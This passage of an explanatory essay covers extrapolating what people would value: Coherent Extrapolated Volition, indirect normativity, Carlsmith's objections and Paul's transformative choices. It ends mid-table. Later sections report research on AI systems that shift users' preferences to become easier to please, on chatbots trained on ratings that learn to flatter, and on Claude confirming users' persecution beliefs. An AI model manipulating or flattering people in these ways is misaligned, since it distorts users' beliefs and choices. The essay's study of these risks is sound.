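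A company could find out what users want by showing a sample of them what each ranking would include and leave out, letting them choose, and asking again a month later. This would cost more than counting clicks, but less than asking every user. If most of the sample kept rejecting posts that they regularly replied to, the company would have good reason to stop treating replies as a sign that people wanted more such posts.

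## Extrapolating what people would come to value

Extrapolation means predicting what a person would come to value after a specified course of learning and reflection. A website can ask its users again after a month which posts they want to see, but someone would have to predict what they would want after another ten years of reading and arguing.

Extrapolation goes further than correcting facts. Learning her true chance of qualifying may change Ana's mind about training, but not how much she would value being a nurse. An adviser who extrapolates also asks how much she would value it after a year of talking to nurses, thinking about what makes a job worthwhile, and noticing how much her father's doubts had affected her. She might then value it more or less than she does now.

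crazy88 and the co-author, Luke Muehlhauser, distinguish this from imagining an ideal version of someone. An ideal Ana has certain qualities, such as knowing everything, and it doesn't matter how she came by them. An extrapolated Ana is what the actual Ana would become by going through particular changes, and she needn't be ideal at all. So anyone who extrapolates has to say what the changes are.

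### From one man's mistake to everyone's wishes

The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is to take box A but his *volition* is to have box B. A Fred who knew where the diamond was would be so much like the real one that we just say "Fred wants box B".

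If Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers, it would be much harder to say how he would want us to program an advanced AI. He would need years of education before he could answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. Yudkowsky nevertheless proposed that such an AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, could think faster, had grown up together for longer, and were more like the people they wish to be. It should then act on those wishes where they agree.

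In a comment on crazy88's essay, Yudkowsky described how the AI might do this. It would first build a model that predicts a person's decisions, mistakes included. If someone is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, the model should predict that they will drink it. The AI would then separate the person's values from their beliefs, replace the beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again, which would now predict that the person would choose water.

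So far, this corrects only factual beliefs. The AI would next run the model for longer so that the model could consider more arguments. It would also give the model accurate knowledge of itself and perhaps some choice about how to change. After doing this for everyone, the AI would look for agreement among the models.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't separate a person's values from their beliefs using behaviour alone, which is a serious difficulty. Yudkowsky imagined that the AI might also have a complete record of the person's brain. That would be much better evidence, but it wouldn't by itself show which processes are values and which are errors. He accepted that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that extracting consistent aims from it would be hard.

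Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows that extrapolation can involve much more than correcting factual mistakes. Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but makes up the excuse that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. Fred needn't have been wrong about Steve for us to reach this conclusion, but we have to favor his wish to be a better person over his wish to kill.

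People would also reflect together in this imagined process, because other people's influence often makes them kinder. But not all influences would count, and the AI might leave out the most appealing trash television, for example. The process, or whoever designs it, has to distinguish growing up from picking up bad habits.

### Acting where the results agree

Yudkowsky suggested judging each predicted wish by three rough measures:

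| Measure | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the wish is | You have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | You won't want a banana if you get one, but will complain if you don't |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to you now | You would need years of education to see why you want it |

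The AI would give less weight to wishes that scored high on these measures. It would also consider how strong and clear a preference was, rather than simply count votes. Yudkowsky thought that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. For example, if each person in the majority had a preference of strength 1 and each person in the minority had one of strength 8 (he offers no formula), then among 100 people the minority would win by 80 to 60.

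He also wanted the AI to be more willing to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose our distant future selves will probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone destroying all the cheesecakes. He wanted the AI to stop and call a programmer if the predictions were too chaotic.

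LessWrong's entry on the proposal quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that people's wishes may not all cohere, despite the word "coherent", and that the AI should act only on the parts that do and keep other options open. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of people who all want not to be killed by an AI but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should protect their lives without interfering with their pizzas.

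Arbital says that if the process found no agreement even about staying alive, the programmers must have chosen a silly way to extrapolate. That seems right, but it means the programmers would be checking the method against what they already believe people want. Arbital also warns them not to keep trying new versions until one gives an acceptable answer. The first version to pass would probably still have faults that the programmers hadn't noticed.

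### Yudkowsky's reasons and doubts

Yudkowsky argued against giving an AI a short list of moral principles. Human psychology includes hundreds of drives, and an AI that served only ten of them might protect people from harm by taking away their freedom. A list would also preserve its writers' mistakes. Arbital's example is ancient Greeks programming an AI to promote glorious deaths in battle. We may be making errors that would look just as bad to our descendants, and extrapolation is meant to find them before an AI makes them permanent.

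He also thought it would be fairer, because the programmers would have no more say than anyone else. Other people would then have less reason to fight for control of the AI. People with different values might accept the same procedure, just as, in Arbital's comparison, two physicists can disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on how to measure it. However, an electron has a mass before anyone measures it, and it is less clear that people have extrapolated values before anyone chooses how to extrapolate them.

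Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point. The AI would predict what people would want to replace it with, which might be a different kind of AI or none. If people would later regret a choice the programmers had made, the AI could change it in advance. But the first version would still have to work well enough to make that prediction.

Within two days of writing the essay, he had decided that his rules for weighing agreement didn't belong in the first version, because they might make it too hard to change the rules later. He also said he might abandon the whole idea in 2005. He considered letting one person look at the predicted future and approve or reject it. That person might catch a disaster, but someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have rejected it because of interracial marriage.

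Arbital's later account is more cautious. It says that nobody should attempt this with their first advanced AI, partly because even "know more" is a complicated, value-laden phrase. It recommends starting with an AI that does limited tasks. People could agree to attempt the larger project afterwards, if they had become very confident of controlling such systems.

It also raises the concern that 90% of humanity might, even after extrapolation, approve of enslaving artificial people. It suggests a veto based on the extrapolated wishes of the people who built the AI. If the result were vetoed, the AI would repeat the process, leaving out anyone whose extrapolated self would ignore everybody else if given unchecked power. If that result were vetoed too, the AI would shut down. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives the builders more say than anyone else, which the proposal was supposed to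 avoid.

Even giving everyone alive an equal say is controversial. One reader of Arbital's page objected that a rich person might prefer to weight people by their present influence, someone old-fashioned might include the dead, and a parent of many children might include future generations. The page answers that living people are a simple group to agree on and can vote to include others. That may be the best practical choice, though it won't satisfy someone who expects the living to vote against them.

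### What the parliament solves

crazy88 and Muehlhauser asked whether Sobel's objections to ideal advisers also threaten this proposal, since extrapolating humanity probably requires extrapolating individuals. Their main reply, as mentioned earlier, is that a way of finding out what people value needn't be perfect, unlike a definition of value. This protects the engineering proposal, but Arbital also presents a theory on which what is right for someone to do just *is* what their extrapolated self would want. Philosophers' objections to definitions still apply to that theory.

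Their parliament of extrapolated selves is meant to avoid three of Sobel's four objections, but its members might still decide that the actual person would be better off dead.

Yudkowsky proposes an answer to this last problem in his comment. As in the reply considered earlier, he blames the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains (typically about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly). But he adds that experimenters can use this tendency to lead people into circular preferences. Any process that makes someone's preferences consistent would therefore have to remove it, whether or not we already think the ordinary life is worth living. This is a better reply than declaring the adviser mistaken, but it doesn't help if the adviser, with consistent preferences, still thinks the life isn't worth living.

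He also doubts that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want his extrapolated self to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would rather judge the possible lives by his current values. This avoids the heroin problem but also limits how much the extrapolated self could learn from experiences that would have changed his values for the better.

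crazy88 and Muehlhauser point out that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, choosing the parliament's members at random could give the mad a majority. A sufficiently detailed simulation might also be conscious, and someone would then have a duty to look after it. One reader asked why a parliament should settle disagreements between versions of a person if it isn't an accepted way to decide whose interests matter more when different people disagree.

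A parliament of different people can also give malicious members far too much power. Arbital had recommended something like Nick Bostrom's parliament because it lets minorities with strong feelings, such as vegans, protect what they care about. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to Bostrom's original rules, under which a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if negotiations fail.

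Suppose 1% of members want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as the ordinary members' heaven would be good.

| Dictator | Chance | Worth to ordinary members | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member | 99% | 1 | 0.99 |
| Malicious member | 1% | −100 | −1.00 |
| Total | 100% | | −0.01 |

Ordinary members would expect to do slightly worse, on average, than if they got nothing. The malicious 1% could therefore demand control of everything in return for not creating hell, and the others would have reason to agree. Yudkowsky concluded that negotiations shouldn't start from a random dictator, and that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this flaw, possibly including him, wasn't smart enough to carry out his proposal.

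### Centuries in an imaginary room

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano tried to describe such a process precisely. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for telling an AI how to find its goal instead of telling it the goal.

According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, Christiano's method starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and specifies an imaginary environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. Whatever goal the brain arrives at becomes the AI's goal. The AI would estimate that goal as best it can, so nobody has to run the whole process. The process can define the goal without being run, just as we can define the number of primes below some enormous number without being able to count them.

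Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible results, but he didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

A precise description doesn't guarantee a sensible answer, because centuries in an artificial environment might warp the person's judgment in ways we can't foresee. A participant in the online discussion *formalizing value extrapolation* also worried that the AI could influence the answer. The imaginary person would presumably think about what the AI was going to do, so the AI might be able to act in a way that led the person to choose an easy goal. The participant considered this a strong argument against the whole approach.

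The choice of environment also matters because people's moral views depend on those around them. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, discussing a different AI design, suggested that what people fundamentally care about leaves their moral views largely undecided, and that competition for status determines much of the rest. Some groups may reward people for refusing to reconsider their views. A person who spends centuries alone escapes that pressure but also loses the friends who might have told them they were going wrong.

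### Is there anything to extrapolate?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the idea attractive but has a deeper objection. He compares people with an imaginary robot whose designers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a particular place in its program. We could make the robot smarter and better informed without changing that instruction, then check that it still wanted paperclips. But if we could do that, we wouldn't need to extrapolate its values, because we could just read the instruction.

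Carlsmith assumes that people have no such instruction. Our beliefs, desires, habits and ways of thinking are mixed up together, so we can't hold our values fixed while improving everything else. The procedure has to turn this mixture into a consistent set of values, and different procedures would do this differently. If there is no independent fact about what we value, we can't choose between procedures by their accuracy, and the one we choose partly creates the values it was supposed to find.

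He gives the example of an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Before reading it, the altruist would probably call it brainwashing, but afterwards he would say that it had opened his eyes. Anyone extrapolating his values has to decide whether to include the novel, and the instruction to "give him more information" doesn't settle that.

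The difficulty grows as the extrapolated self becomes less like the actual one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors and complicated patterns of light, which are computing something humans have no concept for. The vast self says it is a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, which the vast self tells him would be a terrible mistake.

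He would agree with the vast self if he went through the process that produced it, but brainwashing would also leave him agreeing with the self it produced. He can't tell whether the vast self has seen something precious or has become an alien that happens to have started out as him, and he suspects there may be no answer.

### Choosing the procedure

Carlsmith thinks full information is the most promising candidate for a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever they want, because someone who has it isn't missing any facts. But if facts about the world can't tell us what to want for its own sake, having all of them won't either. Fred could know everything about Steve and himself and still have to choose between his hatred and his wish to be rid of it. The order in which he learned things might affect which he chose. Adding empathy, calm or a taste for simple principles to the procedure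 might settle the matter, but whoever added them would be making a value judgment.

Another option, which seems to respect the person, is to use whatever procedure they favour now. But people can be as confused about how to reflect as about anything else. Someone might favour a procedure that settles their beliefs before they have learned much. Or they might discover that their favourite procedure would make them give up something they love, and they could reasonably blame the procedure. This option also gives people's opinions about reflection special authority over their other wishes, for no clear reason.

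Asking instead which procedure people would favour after proper reflection is circular, because we would first have to know what proper reflection is. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would choose. Requiring that people approve of the procedure after going through it doesn't help much, since a man brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't end the problem either. If ten copies of a person reflected for a thousand years, we could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or who checked their reasoning.

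Carlsmith concludes that extrapolated selves can advise us but have no automatic authority over us. People can still make plain mistakes about how to get what they already value. They can also choose to trust some imagined selves more than others, but that choice helps make them who they are. One of his friends was upset that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

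He still uses imaginary advisers. One is a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see how his actions affect other people, but isn't much cleverer than he is. He would take its warnings seriously, partly because it is so ordinary. If the ghost founded a civilisation and its members gradually became incomprehensible, he would trust them less and less.

### Replies to Carlsmith

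The simplest reply is that different procedures might produce similar results. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible, and that partial agreement could be enough for many purposes. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, so spending his life that way would be a mistake. Similarly, the word "bald" has no exact boundary, but some people are definitely bald. This reply works well for clear cases like eating bricks and for avoiding disaster, but it helps Ana less, because well-informed versions of her could easily disagree about nursing.

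One might argue that we lose nothing by deferring to extrapolation, because we gain if the procedures agree, and if they don't, no answer is better than any other. A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that this is true only for people who don't yet know what they value. A committed pacifist, for example, could lose something she considers worth defending if she deferred to a procedure that happened to make her a soldier. The reply seems right, though her confidence might itself rest on a mistake, so she still has some reason to listen to the arguments.

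Another reader suggested treating extrapolation as a temporary theory. People who were very confused about mathematics might once have defined mathematical truth as whatever an ideal version of them would believe. We now have better accounts, and perhaps we will find one for value. If there are independent truths about value, reflection could discover them and Carlsmith's problem would mostly disappear. He thinks this unlikely, partly because it is hard to explain how our moral beliefs would come to match them.

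Christiano agrees that extrapolation doesn't work as a definition but still thinks it is a useful guide, especially while people are too busy competing or avoiding catastrophe to think carefully. He suggests taking small steps, each of which the person approves before taking it. Ana might first get some sleep and a quiet month to think, and could then decide what to do next once rested. A brainwasher couldn't pass this test just by making the victim grateful afterwards, because the victim has to approve the change beforehand.

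Small steps can still add up to a large change. Suppose each version of Ana approves any successor whose value for qualifying is within 10 points of her own. Five approved steps could take her from 100 to 50, although she would have refused to make that change all at once. Another five could take her back, so the approvals don't show which figure is really hers. Christiano doesn't claim that they do, and he expects the method to become less useful once it has fixed the most obvious problems. He also thinks that even the simplest steps involve value judgments, because they can favour one of a person's conflicting desires over another.

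That is a good reason to trust short extrapolations more than long ones. Yudkowsky himself thought that a person helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend shouldn't claim to know what he really wants. Yudkowsky allowed an AI to go further because his reasons for limiting people were that they predict unreliably and are too fond of interfering in each other's lives. But better predictions wouldn't answer Carlsmith, because an AI could know exactly what each version of Fred would want and still be unable to tell which version speaks for him.

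### Checking a simulated reflection

A language model can easily produce a crude extrapolation. Ana's adviser could give the model the transcript of a long interview with her and ask what she would say after a year of reflection. The answer might sound thoughtful and much like Ana, but that wouldn't show that she would ever give it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their program on people's other choices. Testing such a model in a similar way on people's present answers doesn't solve this problem, because the model could pass by copying people's errors along with their values.

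Testing extrapolation requires people who have had the chance to reflect. A researcher could give a model the answers that voters gave before a weekend like America in One Room, along with the briefing booklet, and ask it to predict each voter's answers afterwards. The overall score could be misleading. If 20 out of 100 people changed their minds, a model that predicted no changes would be right 80% of the time. The researcher should therefore check separately how well the model predicted the answers of the 20 who changed, and how many of the others it wrongly predicted would change. A new event would be better for this test, since the results of an old one might be in the model's training data.

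Even a model that predicted well might have learned only what informed people with similar backgrounds tend to think. Like Althaus's statistical method, it would then be giving Ana other people's opinions. To check for this, the adviser could save several predictions before her ward placement, including one based on her interview and one based only on her age, education and job, and compare them with what she says at the end. If the interview prediction was no closer, the test would give no evidence that the model had learned anything specific to Ana.

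## When learning and reflection change the person

The adviser hopes that Ana's ward placement will show what she wants, but it may also change what she wants. Suppose she values qualifying at 50 before she goes and at 80 when she comes back. The placement may have corrected a mistaken idea of the work, or a month among nurses may have made her care about being needed, which had never mattered to her before. Either way, training is now worth 56 to her, more than her present job at 40. But her earlier value of 50 was a mistake only in the first case.

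### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, describes experiences that teach people what something is like, which nobody could have explained beforehand, and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. In the vampire example, friends who have accepted the offer to become one say that life as a vampire is wonderful and that you can't understand it until you try. They are probably sincere, but they are judging that life by a vampire's tastes, which you don't have.

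A person facing a transformative choice can't reliably weigh an outcome's value by its probability in the usual way, because she doesn't know what the outcome is like. Her later self will know, but will also care about different things. Learning more facts may reduce her ignorance, but she would still have to decide whether to use her present values or her later ones.

Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to find out what the new life is like and who you would become. You can answer that without an accurate forecast. But the answer is of little use to an adviser, since people can be curious about a life that would make them miserable.

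In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew keeps the usual calculation but uses a weighted average of how much a person's past, present and future selves value each outcome. She combines this average with her present beliefs about how likely the outcomes are. In this invented example, the figures for training already allow for Ana's 30% chance of failing.

| Ana's self | Weight | Worth of training | Worth of present job |
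|---|---|---|---|
| At 18 | 25% | 70 | 40 |
| Now | 50% | 35 | 40 |
| In ten years | 25% | 70 (if she trains) | 50 (if she stays) |
| Weighted average | | 52.5 | 42.5 |

Ana's present self would stay in her job, but training has the higher average score. If she gave her present self 90% of the weight and split the rest equally, her present job would score 40.5 and training 38.5.

One objection is that the method favours options that produce enthusiastic selves. Suppose the college's induction were so intense that Ana's future self valued training at 140. The average would rise from 52.5 to 70, although nothing about nursing had improved. Ana could give that future self less weight, but she would need a reason to trust it less than the others. The reason can't just be that it has changed, because future selves usually have.

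### "You'll be glad I did it"

People often defend a decision they make for someone else by predicting that the person will later approve of it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended a version of this reasoning for parents, who can treat a restriction as a bet that the child will come to see its point. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) uses a story about the Fratellini family of circus clowns to show how badly this reasoning can go. An old Fratellini said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but it obviously didn't justify what he did.

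John Rawls gave the example of a psychiatrist whose treatment will make a patient give up a philosophical belief and approve of having done so. This effect explains her later approval but doesn't justify the treatment. Howard thinks Rawls dismissed later approval too quickly, because all our values have causes. A child whose parents force her to take piano lessons may come to love music and be able to say what is good about it. She would then approve of the lessons for her own reasons, even though she got those reasons from the lessons.

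A person's approval of a change in herself is good evidence that the change was good only if she would have been much less likely to approve of a bad one. In an invented example, a programme benefits half of its participants and harms the other half. Afterwards, 95% of those it benefits approve, but so do 90% of those it harms, because it has changed their standards too. If a participant approves, the chance that she benefited rises from 50% to only 51%, whereas if she disapproves, it falls to 33%. An adviser can therefore learn more from regret than from gratitude, because regret is rare when a change alters people's standards.

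What the person approves of also matters. In another of Howard's examples, a parent gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and wins. The child can be glad to have the money and still think the gamble was wrong.

Elizabeth Harman, whose work Howard discusses, imagines a hearing mother deciding whether to give her deaf baby cochlear implants. The mother predicts that if she decides against them she will be glad, because she will love the person her son becomes. Harman thinks this gladness would be reasonable but would not be evidence that she had chosen well, because it would come from her attachment to him. Howard replies that the problem extends beyond attachment. Someone who could either work on a paper or catch up with an old friend might be glad whichever they did. The mistake is to predict the person's attitude to only one option.

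Howard's solution is to predict how the person would feel under each option and ask whether each attitude would be reasonable.

| Decision | If it happens | If it doesn't | What the attitudes support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on a paper instead of seeing a film | Glad | Sorry | Working |
| Breaking a boy's legs so that he can be a clown | Glad, perhaps only because he has few options left | Glad, with good reason | Leaving his legs alone |
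| Giving a deaf baby implants | Glad, with good reason | Glad, with good reason | Neither |
| Sending Milo to school | Sorry | Sorry | Neither |

Milo, the hero of the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, wants to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. When the attitudes support neither option, the parents have to decide on other grounds.

The clown and the deaf child would both be glad either way, so their gladness doesn't distinguish the two cases. Howard distinguishes them by asking whether the gladness might be adaptive. The father has to admit that broken legs leave his son fewer options, while the mother can reasonably deny that deafness leaves her child fewer. Someone who disagrees with her about deafness will get a different result. Applying the test therefore requires a judgment about the options themselves, which predictions of gladness can't provide.

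But it does make transformative choices easier in one respect. Parents don't have to imagine what deafness or an implant is like, because they can ask people who have lived with each. Ana's adviser could also talk to nurses and people who turned nursing down. If most people in both groups are content, the adviser will need some other reason to recommend either option.

### When a system changes the person it serves

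*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In a Markov decision process, the usual model of an AI system's decisions, the system acts, the situation changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In the paper's model, the action can also change the person's cognitive state, meaning their preferences, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects how they judge what the system does. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so a person may score the same action differently after their state changes.

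In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he goes back to normal. Normal Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to conspiracy theories. Suppose he starts out normal and the system acts three times.

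| Who scores the actions | Leave him alone three times | Show him theories three times | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 | Leave him alone |
| Bob as he is at each moment | 30 | 100 | Show him theories |
| Bob as he ends up | 30 | 300 | Show him theories |

In the middle row, Bob scores the first theory at −100. By the time he sees the next two, he has changed, and he scores each at 100. The last two rows assume that a point means the same to both versions of Bob. The conflict doesn't depend on that assumption, since the conspiracy theorist himself would give −300 to being left alone three times.

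Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising she has more energy, and wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. It seems natural to follow the preferences Bob had before the system manipulated him, but the ones Diana has after exercising. No rule that uses only the numbers can give both answers, so the designer has to say what makes one influence acceptable and the other not.

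The researchers compared eight standards that a system could follow.

| Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Can reward changing people so that they are easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Rewards almost any change that leaves the person pleased |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Ignores improvements the system could help the person make |
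| The person's at each moment, with no change to how their preferences would have developed | Often allows only inaction |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Can still reward clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Those of one version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Those of every version the person could become, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

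"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares standards for how an AI should act when it can change what people want. It finds that every standard either risks influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious standards would stop a system from showing a user conspiracy theories, but it would also stop an AI trainer from nudging a client to exercise. The paper groups coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, with the standards that treat one version of a person's preferences as correct.

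Trusting a person's earliest preferences isn't safe either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this wish will encourage him to become one, and will keep encouraging him after he comes to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues think some existing systems already follow standards like these. A recommender trained to maximise clicks roughly follows people's preferences at each moment. A chatbot trained on people's ratings follows something closer to their final preferences, because people rate the answers after reading them. This training can reward the chatbot for flattering or persuading the raters.

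They also prove a general result for simple cases in which a person can change only once, permanently. If the changed person would be easier to please on average, a system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will change him, provided it plans far enough ahead. A shorter planning horizon doesn't reliably prevent this, since clickbait satisfies people immediately and its drawbacks come later.

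These examples show that each standard can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. The model also assumes that the designer can say what would have happened if the system had done nothing. That is hard to say for a news feed, because it has to show people something.

### A limit on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems will inevitably affect what people want, so designers should govern how people's preferences change as well as try to satisfy them. They propose five limits on a system trying to help someone. It shouldn't set the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values against each other. Looking back at the end, the person should endorse what happened. The person's preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone. Factual errors that affect the person's preferences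 shouldn't grow. And the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

A successful manipulator could pass the endorsement test, so the other four matter a great deal. The limit on movement would help with the small steps described earlier, in which Ana went from 100 to 50 by approving five changes of 10 points each. Kanwal and Tran compare the person at every step with where she would otherwise have been. If Ana would have stayed at 100, the gap grows from 10 to 50. A maximum gap of 20 would stop the process after the second step, even though she approved of every step.

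The same limit could stop a good teacher or therapist. Kanwal and Tran therefore allow other comparisons, such as what a student would come to want with a human tutor. They also accept that leaving people alone is the wrong comparison when addiction or discrimination has shaped what they want. But the proposal leaves open which comparison to use, how large the limit should be and how to measure preferences. For now it is a list of things to measure and control, and nobody has shown that a system built this way would work.

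### What flattering chatbots do

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a controlled comparison of two kinds of AI reply to people in a conflict with someone else. One kind was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people or agreed with them too readily, and the other wasn't. The researchers also varied how human the AI seemed. The table shows how much sycophancy changed people's average answers, in points on the rating scale. (The right-hand column comes from adding two of the study's estimates.)

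| People's rating | Effect when the AI seemed less human | Effect when it seemed more human |
|---|---|---|
| How sure they were of being in the right | +2.1 | +2.0 |
| How likely they were to repair the conflict | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| How likely they were to use the AI again | +0.8 | +0.2 |

Sycophancy made people surer of themselves and less willing to make up with the other person, however human the AI seemed. A second set of estimates shows smaller effects in the same directions, about 1.0 for sureness and −0.5 for willingness to make up. Accounting for the type of conflict hardly changed these estimates.

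The researchers controlled which replies people got, so the difference probably didn't arise because one group was in the right more often. At least one group must therefore have misjudged its conflicts on average. The comparison doesn't show which group did, how either would have judged without an AI, or whether anyone went on to repair the conflict. People who are in the right may also have nothing to apologise for. But when people are surer of being right merely because a chatbot agreed with them, their confidence is a poor guide to whether they should apologise.

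Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. Using a tool that protects users' privacy, they rated conversations for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might persuade her that the forest is scrubland, press her into caring less about nature, or write a public comment for her that doesn't reflect her view.

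The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it declared someone in the user's life "toxic", or wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word.

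These rates measure the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users valued or what they did next. Someone who asks for help with a break-up message, for example, may have been thinking about the break-up for months. More direct signs of harm came from users who regretted sending messages Claude had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Their regret is better evidence than approval would be, though people may also regret a message simply because it went badly.

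Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may conflict with users' long-term interests, but add that people may simply like to defer. In either case, training on such ratings could reinforce the pattern. They also tested a model trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential for distortion.

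Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. Different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

### Telling information from steering

Ana's adviser will influence her too, if only by choosing which ward she visits. A simple check is to ask her what she believes before and after they talk. If she now wants to train but still thinks her chance of qualifying is 20%, something other than the true figure has changed her mind. But an adviser can steer her with facts alone, for instance by telling her ten true stories about happy nurses and none about those who left. To catch this, someone should also ask Ana about things the adviser didn't mention, such as how many nurses give up in their first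 year.

A college with many applicants could randomly send half of them to an adviser who favours nursing and half to one who doesn't. If 70% of the first group apply for nursing and only 30% of the second do, at least one adviser is doing more than passing on the same facts. If both groups apply at about the same rate, neither adviser's opinion is making much difference. But this comparison would miss any bias the advisers share, such as a belief that a career matters more than free time.

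The adviser could also tell Ana what they are doing and why. Suppose they chose the hospital's friendliest ward hoping she would apply. If she values qualifying less once she knows this, part of the rise from 50 to 80 probably came from the choice of ward. Being open doesn't remove every influence, though, since people can know what an advertisement is for and still want the product.

Before the placement, the adviser could ask which changes she would welcome. She might be happy to find hospitals less frightening, but not to care less about seeing her family. If she comes back caring less about seeing them, the adviser should remind her of what she said. This protects her from changes she can foresee and would object to, but it could also count against a good change she couldn't have appreciated beforehand.

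Asking again a month later would reveal whether enthusiasm fades once the nurses and the adviser are no longer around. But the effects of steering can also last. Some of the people in Sweden still held the altered opinion a week later.

If Ana has accurate beliefs, knows why the adviser chose that ward, and a month later still values qualifying at 80, the adviser has little reason to suspect steering. But she may not have valued it at 80 before the placement, and the adviser shouldn't tell her she did.

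## Deciding whether to act on the stated or the corrected preference

Ana has turned down the nursing course, and her adviser suspects that she would have accepted if she had known her chance of qualifying. Suppose the adviser could enrol her anyway. Enrolling her would be paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. The adviser would first have to answer three questions.

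Is the correction right? The adviser needs to know that Ana would choose training once she knew the true figure, and she might not.

Ana's corrected preference may differ from what is good for her. If she were well informed, she might choose nursing because her town is short of nurses, although she would be happier in her present job. The adviser would then be right about what she wants but wrong to say that training is better for her.

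Knowing what someone would want if their preference were corrected does not by itself give anyone else the right to act on it. A surgeon can be certain that an operation would save a patient, and that the patient would later be glad of it, and still have no right to operate on a competent adult who refuses. Similarly, a friend may argue with Ana and the college may repeat its offer, but it doesn't follow that either may sign the form for her.

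### What overriding Ana would gain

Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 60% chance that Ana refused training because of a false belief. In that case, she values qualifying at 100 but thinks her chance of qualifying is 20% when it is really 70%, so training would leave her 30 points better off than her present job. The adviser thinks there is a 40% chance that she knows the odds and values qualifying at 50, in which case training would leave her 5 points worse off.

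| What the adviser does | If she has a false belief (60%) | If she knows the odds (40%) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
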